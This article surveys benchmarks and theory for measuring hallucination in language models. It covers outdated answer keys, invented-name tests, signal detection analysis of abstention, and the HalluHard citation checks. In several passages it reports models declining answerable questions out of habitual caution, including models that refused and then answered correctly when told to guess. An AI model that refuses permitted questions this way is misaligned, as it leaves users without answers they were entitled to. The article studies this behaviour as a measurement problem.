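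An outdated answer key penalises models for giving current answers. With a key from 2021, "Wolf" is correct and "Shapiro" is an error. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model gave an up-to-date answer that didn't match the key. This happened on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the benchmark, and on 9% to 15% for the older Llama-2-7B. In a manual check, their lookup was accurate only about 90% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an error rate of about 10% can't account for drift of 24% or more.

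Some researchers replace the fixed key with a live database. In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) checked the answers of 24 models against Wikidata, a public database that its users keep updating. But they update it unevenly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited Wikidata-based questions about obscure subjects and found that about 75% of the questions on company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Roku was still listed in Los Gatos, though it had moved to San Jose in 2019.

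Outdated facts probably contributed little to the original AA-Omniscience scores. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, the year the benchmark launched. They consider it reasonable for models with older training data to lose those points, since users benefit from recent knowledge. The estimate covers only 2025, so a model whose data end in 2023 could lose more, because it would also miss whatever became known in 2024. The estimate also predates the October 2026 revision.

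### Tests of changing facts

FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to test current knowledge directly. It includes questions whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast, as well as questions that rest on a false premise. Its makers update the answers. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) refines this scheme by also classifying questions by whether the rate of change is stable. For example, a governor leaves office on a known timetable, while a football club can dismiss its coach at any time.

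Bang and colleagues rule out FreshQA as a hallucination benchmark because a model can fail it just by having outdated training data. Its successors mostly test models that can search the web, so outdated training data is less likely to explain a wrong answer. *SealQA* (2025) consists of questions for which search results conflict or mislead. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined questions from FreshQA, SealQA and InfoDeepSeek in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*.

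| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 49% |

The percentages imply a set of only 144 questions, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gain from search is large for all three. Hu and colleagues analysed the remaining failures of the top two models and found that the most common cause was conflicting evidence, where the model retrieved the page with the right answer but relied on a different page. They also found faults in the reference answers, and 76% of these faults arose because the correct answer had changed since the reference was written.

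*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested simpler questions of the form "Who is the current CEO of Company X?", whose answers had all changed after the models' training data ended. In the revised version of the study, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic could search up to twice per question and reached 61% to 71% accuracy. They answered 6% to 12% of the questions without searching and got all of those wrong.

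Kale attributes most of the other failures to poor search queries and poor sources, and few to misuse of a good source, which seems to contradict Hu and colleagues. They may disagree partly because they label failures differently. When a model relies on an old page, Kale's scheme would count it as a source problem, while Hu and colleagues' would count it as a model misled by a distracting page.

Search also changes how HalluLens's definitions apply to the governor question. If the search results include a page that names Shapiro and the model still answers "Wolf", the answer contradicts part of the model's input. If an older page in the same results names Wolf, the answer also agrees with another part. The definitions don't specify which page the answer should be checked against.

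### Outdated answers and invented ones

Elbadry and colleagues measured outdated and invented answers separately. They used Wikidata to build dated histories of who held each of 1,342 positions (heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners). They then asked six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters 3,511 questions about particular years. Where the holder had changed after a model's training data ended, they sorted the model's wrong answers by whether the name matched the holder at that cutoff, an earlier holder or nobody in the recorded history.

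Three of the models have the same assumed cutoff, June 2024, so they faced the same set of changed facts:

| Model | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | No recorded holder | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 71 | 135 | 262 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 41 | 187 | 257 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 | 18 | 226 | 263 |

The totals are almost equal, as expected when none of the models could have learned the new names, so a test that counted only errors would find little difference between them. However, about half of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers were names of real former holders, compared with 14% of Qwen's. Elbadry and colleagues caution that an unmatched name isn't always invented, because the history may be incomplete or the matching may have failed. But gaps in Wikidata should affect all three models alike, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

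The two kinds of error also differ in the models' internal activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell answers that named an earlier holder from answers that matched nobody. Given a random pair with one answer of each kind, on facts it hadn't seen, the probe ranked the two correctly 89% to 99% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probe may partly detect how familiar the subject is, since a model is more likely to recall a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain than of a small Croatian club. They checked for this only in another probe, which detects whether a fact has changed since the cutoff.

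That other probe scored between 80% and 93% on the same measure, while methods based on a model's uncertainty or on signs that its answer is wrong stayed close to chance. Models often give outdated answers confidently. Of the answers that named an earlier holder, 31% had less uncertainty than the typical correct answer. This is a problem for the idea that all hallucinations come from guessing when unsure, because a model that has learned to decline when its uncertainty is high would still answer "Wolf" if its uncertainty were low.

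A model can instead decline any question that might concern recent events, but it may then also decline many questions whose answers haven't changed. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) reports that GPT-4 declined 95% of questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers hadn't.

Elbadry and colleagues measured how much a part of each layer contributed to the word the model produced, and found nearly the same pattern for outdated and unmatched answers (an average correlation of 0.94). This suggests that the models produce both kinds of answer in much the same way, even though a probe can tell the two apart from the models' internal states. All six models are small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

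### A single definition with a reference to fill in

Perhaps all of these errors are one thing measured against different references. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, make this case. They define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world that shows in the output, and argue that every existing definition assumes three things:

- a reference world W, which settles what is true and may be a document, the real world or the current state of a web page
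- a view V, which is the part of W that the model can see
- a conflict policy P, which determines which source wins when two disagree.

Given an input x, the reference and the policy assign each claim c in the output a value T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) is false for at least one claim. For a summary, W is only the source document. For a question without documents, V is empty and W is normally the real world.

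This covers the governor, but the verdict depends on W and P. Suppose that somebody asks in 2024 who the governor of Pennsylvania is:

| Reference and policy | "Wolf" | "Shapiro" |
|---|---|---|
| The real world overrides the model's memory | false | true |
| Text from before September 2022 decides, and the latest text wins | true | false |
| An article from 2021 that the user supplied overrides everything else | true | false |
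| The newest search result wins, and it is an old article that a website has just republished | true | false |

For open questions, Liu and colleagues use the policy in the first row, so they would call "Wolf" a hallucination, but Bang and colleagues would not. The case in the last row could realistically mislead a model. Hu and colleagues built a test with republished pages like this one because, in earlier tests, a model could succeed just by choosing the newest document.

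The choice of reference also changes the rates. If the reference is the real world, all 262 of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers about changed facts are hallucinations. If it is the latest training data, the 56 answers that named the holder at the cutoff no longer count, which leaves 79%. If support anywhere in the training data is enough, only the 135 unmatched names count, or 52%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the same three references give 100%, 93% and 86%.

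Besides W and P, the tester also chooses how to treat claims that the reference can't confirm or refute. The definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, so an invented detail of this kind isn't one unless the tester adds a rule that whatever the reference omits is false. HalluLens's graders count unverifiable answers to short questions as hallucinations.

Liu and colleagues put a confident answer in a separate class, incentive errors, if the model detects its own uncertainty but answers anyway. However, their formal definition uses only the output, so it can't distinguish a wrong guess from a mistaken belief.

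The computer scientist Ehud Reiter raises a different objection, that a yes-or-no label is too crude. His *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives the example of a basketball report that says a player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Each claim is literally true but together they give the reader a false belief, which Reiter would count as a hallucination. He also argues that a system with more errors can be preferable if fewer of them are harmful. In a medical summary, for instance, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting matters much more than wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was.

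Liu and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the tester's choices, and reply that their definition is meant to make those choices explicit. Most benchmarks already assume a reference and a policy without stating them, and anyone who reports a hallucination rate should state both. Liu and colleagues propose building tests from fully specified worlds such as chess, where a program can check any claim about a position against the board and the rules. That would end disputes about the reference, but a model's error rate on chess positions wouldn't measure how often it names the wrong governor.

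This is good advice for benchmark designers, but it unifies the definitions without unifying the measurements. Liu and colleagues expect that a model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about facts, because the two tests use different references. Speed is one quantity even though it is always relative to something, and anyone who knows a train's speed can convert a passenger's speed relative to the train into speed relative to the ground. Nobody can convert hallucination rates this way, because the difference between two references varies from model to model. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B made almost the same number of errors when checked against the world, but Qwen made two thirds more than Gemma when answers with any support in the training data were not counted as errors.

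## Questions about things that do not exist: invention and habitual refusal

Questions about something that doesn't exist avoid most disputes over the reference. No article or database describes the thing, so any description a model gives must be made up. HalluLens includes such a task, and *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides a much larger one, built from 62,411 made-up terms and names. A low hallucination rate on such a test could mean that a model recognises what it doesn't know, but it could also mean that the model declines many questions, including ones it could answer.

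### How to invent a name

Jung and Gonen start from real terms in medicine, science and law, and real names of events, places and creative works. To make a new term, a program joins parts of existing words ("enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule") and uses such words to replace half the words in a real term, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". To make a new name, it attaches a rarer word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". The program then searches a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discards any candidate it finds there, which removed 28% of them. A web search later flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but leaving those out hardly changed the results.

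The main questions ask whether an invented thing exists, what it means, when it appeared or happened, and where. Another language model judges whether each reply abstains, for example by expressing doubt or suggesting that the user meant something else. The hallucination rate is the share of all replies that don't abstain. No description of an invented thing can be correct, so for these questions the rate is the same whether the denominator is all replies or only those not counted as correct.

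| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Average of the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 51% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46% | 87% | 73% |

The six models together hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The second question takes the thing's existence for granted, and all six models invented more in response to it. The effect is larger in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted 4% of a sample of invented terms as real, but when asked where the terms came from, it answered as if they existed 73% of the time. It apparently has some signal that the terms are unfamiliar, which it uses when asked whether they are real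 but not when asked where they came from. The 4% could also come from a habit of answering "no" to questions about existence, and a test that uses only invented terms can't rule that out.

Newer and larger models don't consistently do better. The invention rates, averaged over the four questions and both kinds of concept, are 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 21% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Llama-3.3-70B invented more than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The rates also miss some inventions. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions, and 11 contained a false or invented claim about something related.

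To test whether the models declined selectively, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in the document collection. Many models declined far more often on the invented concepts than on the real ones. But the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, also tended to decline more on the real ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that part of these models' success may come from a general tendency to decline. This fits Llama-3.1-8B's results on HalluLens, where it declined 83% of short questions based on Wikipedia.

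However, the models often declined a question about a real concept because the question didn't apply, replying for instance that the concept has no particular date or place of origin. Such refusals aren't excessive caution, so a fair comparison needs real concepts for which the question has an answer.

Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts, which appear at most 15 times in the collection. The correlation with abstention on common concepts was only 0.31. The models seem to respond to how familiar a name is, which is a good but imperfect guide to whether the thing exists.

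### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a standard way in psychology to analyse decisions based on an imperfect signal. In a hearing test, for example, a person listens for a faint tone in noise and reports whether it was there. Someone who says "yes" very readily will catch most of the tones but also report many that never sounded. The theory separates how well the person hears from how readily they say "yes".

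Suppose every name is familiar to a model to some degree, and the model answers when the familiarity is above a threshold. Real names are more familiar on average than invented ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means the model is cautious, and a negative c means it answers readily.

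Testers can't see the familiarity, but they can estimate both quantities from two percentages. Let H be the share of questions about real names that the model answers, and F the share of questions about invented names that it answers. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

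In two hypothetical models, A and B, the familiarity of invented names averages 0 and that of real names averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Model A answers when familiarity is above 0.5, and model B when it is above 1.5. Model C also has a threshold of 1.5, but it is worse at telling real names from invented ones because its real names average only 1.

| Model | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Answers about real names | Answers about invented names |
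|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| B | 2 | +0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| C | 1 | +1.0 | 31% | 7% |

A and B are equally good at telling real names from invented ones, but A's hallucination rate on the invented names is more than four times B's. B and C have the same hallucination rate, but C achieves it by declining more than two thirds of the questions about real names. A test that contained only invented names would score B and C the same and A much worse.

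A high rate can therefore come from a poor signal or from a low threshold. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) list a badly set response criterion, or threshold, among the possible causes of a hallucination, along with poor calibration and weak tracking of sources. A developer can correct the threshold without teaching the model anything new, but this won't help a model that can't tell real names from invented ones.

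The theory fits language models only approximately. The formulas above assume that familiarity varies equally for real and invented names. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar assumption on three small models. It treated the probability a model assigned to its own answer as evidence that the answer was right. In 168,000 trials, this evidence consistently varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. When the variation differs like this, d′ calculated from a single pair of percentages depends partly on where the threshold is. Cacioli also found that temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changed sensitivity and criterion together, because it changed the answers themselves.

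Changes meant to affect only readiness mostly affect the criterion. For a set of judgements by language models, *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a reliable shift in the criterion in all 14 comparisons where no condition was at an extreme, and a reliable shift in sensitivity in three of them. The criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a tester who reports a criterion has to report the prompt too.

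### Equal matches and twice as many hallucinations

A real pair of models comes close to the example of A and B. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, drew random entries from Wikidata and asked 25 models for an overview of each, including three specific facts such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. A program sorts the replies into abstentions, replies that resemble the entry's Wikipedia description closely enough to count as a match, and hallucinations. Two of the smallest models matched exactly the same share of entries:

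| Model | Matched | Hallucinated | Abstained | Hallucinated, share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% | 60% |

Gemma attempted about 29 more questions per hundred than Llama but got no more matches. Robertson and colleagues infer that the two models know about the same amount and that Llama's hallucination rate is lower because it abstains more. That is plausible, but the totals don't prove it, because Llama may have declined questions it could have answered well. In that case, it knows more than Gemma and is too cautious. To find out, a tester would have to make Llama answer the questions it declined.

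The two models did not differ in how often they got details wrong. When a reply matched the entry, the program also checked the three requested facts, and about 52% of them were wrong or missing for both models. The matching is rough, since it agreed with human judgement 79% of the time. The benchmark's main score depends heavily on abstention, which earns one of the three available points. Llama scored 29% and Gemma 20%, and nearly all of that gap comes from the credit for abstaining.

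A test needs both kinds of question to estimate sensitivity properly. In AGENTABSTAIN, by Liu and colleagues, every task that an agent should decline has a version that it should carry out. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78, while the criterion moved towards acting. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined, down from about 71%, but needlessly declined only about 9% of the others, down from about 21%. A test that contained only the tasks to decline would have ranked GPT-5.5 lower, although it was better at telling the two kinds apart. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, sensitivity stayed nearly the same (1.27 and 1.32) and only the readiness to act clearly increased.

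Models with similar overall scores can also behave in opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that had almost the same accuracy on a test of when to use a software tool. They scored 0.65 and 0.64, with equal weight given to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. One model rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

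Dong and colleagues then measured both quantities in 44 open models by asking whether a tool suits a situation. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but the criterion could differ widely between models of the same size. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers could also move a model's criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity by adjusting its internal activations.

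The new test's ranking of models by sensitivity agreed with the rankings from three of four other tests of when to act, but a model's criterion on the new test didn't consistently predict its criterion on the others. These tests concern actions and missing information more than invented facts, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the tendency to answer without knowing may not be one property, and a model that usually declines questions about invented diseases could still readily answer questions about invented court cases.

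### Other questions that a model should decline

An invented name is only one reason for a model to decline a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. In one example, the user asks how much of a drug prescribed per kilogram to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight, so a model has to invent the weight to supply a dose.

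The main measure is recall, the share of the questions a model should decline that it does decline. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, because a model that declined everything would have a recall of 100%. They found precision was generally high and therefore concentrated on recall.

But precision depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Suppose a model declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 80%. With four times as many unanswerable questions, its precision is 94%, although its behavior is the same. The share of answerable questions that the model declines doesn't depend on this mix, and it is also needed to calculate d′.

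No model was best on every dataset. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions about unknowable things to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention. More accurate models abstained better on school mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on FreshQA when the answer had changed since their training. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall. A single score for "knowing when not to answer" would average over these differences.

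The 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training comes from only two pairs of models, but other experiments in the paper support it. Letting one of the reasoning models think longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention mostly improved during the early stages and fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

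The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer anyway. This looks more like a badly set threshold for abstaining than a failure to notice the problem. An instruction that described when to abstain also raised recall without significantly lowering precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if an instruction produces more justified abstentions and few unjustified ones, the model must already have had some of the necessary information.

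Evidence from inside the models supports this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports an internal score whose sign matched whether a model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but 27% of the unanswerable ones still fell on the answering side. Moving the threshold would catch some of those, but the model would also decline more answerable questions.

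Later tests of reasoning models are less clear. Jung and Gonen found high rates of invention in those they tested, but GPT-OSS-20B invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. That comparison is weak because the model often ran out of space before finishing at the medium setting. It completed only a quarter of its replies there to questions about where an invented term came from.

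### Does declining an answer carry information?

Signal detection theory is useful here only if a model's decisions to decline are related to what it knows. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, tested this with 20 models and 524 questions on subjects such as learning, attention and social understanding. For most of the questions, a model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Cacioli calculated the correlation between whether an answer was kept and whether it was correct. A correlation of 1 would mean the model kept all its correct answers and withdrew all its wrong ones, and 0 would mean its decisions were unrelated to correctness.

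The correlation averaged 0.18 across 16 of the models and was statistically significant in 14 of them, so the decisions carried some information, but not much. The other four models, which Cacioli had classified as giving uninformative responses, averaged −0.20. That average comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1, which was at −0.80, while the other three were close to zero.

The contrast between the two groups is partly built into the classification, though Cacioli treats it as independent evidence that the classification works. One rule classified a model as uninformative if it withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones, which by itself makes the correlation negative. Three of the four models met that rule. The significant correlations in the 14 other models are better evidence, since the classification didn't guarantee them.

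The study also complicates the finding about reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which Cacioli treats as its counterpart without reasoning training. A reasoning version of Qwen 80B instead kept 97% of its wrong answers, compared with 78% for the ordinary version. R1's result is so extreme that it may be partly an artefact, since the published table of its choices covers only 248 of the 524 questions and the model may have misread the labels. Even without R1, the study gives no reason to expect reasoning training to shift all models in the same direction. Twelve of the 20 models also gave inconsistent results when Cacioli compared their decisions before and after answering.

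The format of a question can change how often a model abstains, even when what the model knows stays the same. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic puzzles in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

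The choice of word had little effect on the models' answers. They chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". Changing the labels to A, B and C made little difference either.

Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. As evidence, they took the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, when guessing would give 50%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 32%, since 32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%. On that assumption, the models knew the answer in about a third of these abstentions and would have been guessing in the rest.

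There is also an innocent explanation for part of the increase. A third option makes the problem harder because the model has to rule out that the premises leave the matter open, as well as decide which of the other two answers is more likely.

The models could still tell unanswerable puzzles from answerable ones to a considerable extent. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the puzzles for which it was the right answer and on 34.5% of the others, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.4. They would have looked excellent if tested only on the unanswerable puzzles, and far too ready to answer "Unknown" if tested only on the answerable ones.

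### Answerable twins

A test can separate invention from caution only if it pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one. The two should be as similar as possible in wording and subject, so that the model can't tell them apart by style. Kirichenko and colleagues paired each original mathematics problem with a version that lacked the information needed to solve it. Dong and colleagues instead reversed the situation, asking about using a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that always said "yes" would get one right and the other wrong.

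Invented names are harder to match with real ones. Common real names are so familiar that they make the task too easy. A rare name is a better match, provided that reliable sources record the answer to the question. Even then, the match may be imperfect. When Jung and Gonen asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how specific the names sounded, rare real names of events and works averaged 3.6 and invented ones averaged 2.6. A model could use that difference to identify some of the invented names.

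Refusals are harder to interpret for real names than for invented ones, because a model should decline to describe a real festival if it has never learned anything about it. A tester can ask about each real name twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to give a best guess. If the model declines the first time but answers correctly when told to guess, that suggests excessive caution, though a few of those guesses will be lucky. Claude Opus 4.5 showed this kind of caution in the open-rubric experiment.

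The results should then include at least two percentages, the share of invented names that the model describes and the share of known real names that it declines to describe. Repeating the test with prompts that encourage more or less caution would show how one changes with the other, without assuming equal spreads. This could show whether Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 7.3% on invented names reflects good judgement about what it knows or a habit of refusing.

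## HalluHard: invented sources and misreported sources

A lawyer who gets a model's summary of a court ruling has to check whether the ruling exists and whether the summary is accurate. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made both checks on thousands of claims from models with and without web search. If models have a single tendency to hallucinate, a remedy that stops them from inventing sources should also make them misreport real ones less often.

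### From a question to a verdict

HalluHard has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that the accused had planned to be a thousand miles away. A language model wrote the questions about research from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

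Each conversation has three turns. After the first and second replies, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Every prompt tells the tested model to put a citation in the text wherever it relies on a source. Outside programming, the check then runs as follows:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from each reply, taking only those that cite a source and state what it contains. The testers draw up to five per reply.
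2. The judge, a version of GPT-5-mini, searches the web for the source in up to five rounds and downloads web pages and PDFs.
3. A program selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. The judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether the passages support the claim.

A reference error means the cited source doesn't exist or the citation gets its details wrong. For example, citing "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" would be a reference error, because Fan and colleagues made up that title for another test. A content error means the source doesn't fully support the claim. In their example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that never change. A claim with either error counts as a hallucination.

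The judge is strict about both. It rejected a reference to a real physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, so the share of reference errors is higher than the share of invented sources. It also rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample classroom questions that aren't in the book.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the claims in ten replies to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of the references and 88% of the content verdicts, while the students agreed with each other on about 93% of both. An older method that reads only search snippets agreed with the students on 82% of the content verdicts. It sometimes rejected true claims because the supporting passage was deeper in the document.

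Fan and colleagues accept the HalluLens definition of hallucination but point out that a model may have learned a fact from somewhere other than Wikipedia. Requiring a citation gives the judge a specific document to check and also changes what counts as an error. A true statement fails if the cited paper doesn't contain it, and an accurate report of a superseded medical guideline passes. False statements without citations aren't counted.

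Programming replies rarely cite sources, so for these the judge looks for code that relies on things that don't exist, such as an invented package or the function `pandas.read_jsonl`. One such error is enough for the whole reply to count as a hallucination.

### What search repairs

Fan and colleagues report reference errors and content errors separately for two models on research questions. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but its content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%.

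These two percentages overlap, because the judge can hardly credit an invented paper with supporting a claim. The instructions that Fan and colleagues print, which are for the legal questions, tell it to record a content error whenever the reference fails. The research figures fit the same rule, since the share of claims with either error is at most 1.5 points above the share with a content error. Subtracting the reference errors from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cite a source correctly and misreport it:

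| Model | All hallucinated claims | Reference errors | Correctly cited but misreported | Misreported, share of correctly cited claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2 Thinking's reference errors but left the overall share of claims that misreported their source almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence for two separate causes than it seems, because some claims that had cited invented papers now cited real ones, which they could misreport. Among correctly cited claims, the misreported share fell from 66% to 49%, so search also reduced GPT's content errors, though much less than its reference errors. For Opus, search greatly reduced both.

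With search, GPT and Opus made reference errors about equally often, but GPT misreported correctly cited sources twice as often as Opus. Nobody could have predicted that difference from their reference error rates alone.

Part of the gap may come from the models' choice of sources. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited many more encyclopaedic pages and GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. GPT may therefore have cited real papers with access to little more than their titles and summaries. A tool can help a model find a paper without letting it read the paper.

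These findings are compatible with hallucination being one thing. The model may always fill gaps in its information with something plausible, while search closes some gaps better than others. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that content errors are so much more common because titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper or a function usually appear only in the full text. This is plausible, but even if hallucination is a single tendency, the rate doesn't measure that tendency alone. Two models equally ready to fill gaps would still get different rates if their search tools left them with different gaps.

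The effect of search also varied by field:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved GPT's rate in programming and lowered Opus's rate in law. GPT's rate in law and Opus's rate in programming rose by about two to three points, but these increases could be chance, so they don't show that search did harm. A developer who tested search only on Opus's code would have concluded that it doesn't work.

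The average in the last column combines two units. The programming figure is the share of replies with at least one error, while the other figures are the share of claims that failed. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus with search still gives incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. But a "case" can be a claim or a whole reply, and some of the failed claims are true statements with a faulty citation.

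Longer reasoning had uneven effects too. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Opus cited more as it reasoned more, and the number of checkable claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Because the rate was nearly constant, the number of faulty claims rose from about 550 to about 650.

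### Later turns

In law, medicine and research, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new prompt includes the whole conversation so far. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. For seven models without search, the share ranged from just under 4% (Opus, 10 of 256) to 20% (GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 34 of 166).

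Those numbers are too small for copying to account for much of the rise. Ten repeated references can't have much effect on the error rate for Opus, which got more than four fifths of its research claims wrong. Earlier mistakes could still influence a model in subtler ways. For instance, it could keep citing papers from memory because it has already done so. Replacing the wrong references in the conversation with correct ones before the next turn would test this.

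In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to invent code. In other subjects, narrowing may have raised the rate. The simulated user in the legal conversations was instructed to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, and more specific legal questions need more obscure sources. If so, some of the increase comes from harder questions and not from the length of the conversation. Either way, we can't predict the rate for conversations from the rate for single questions without knowing what the later questions are like.

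### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer and when they make something up. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for invented ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents the artist of "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work.

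Models tended to decline questions about invented items and to hallucinate about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains no traces of an invented item but a few of an obscure real one, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. A low hallucination rate on made-up names, such as those in PHANTOMBENCH, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable about a little-known paper.

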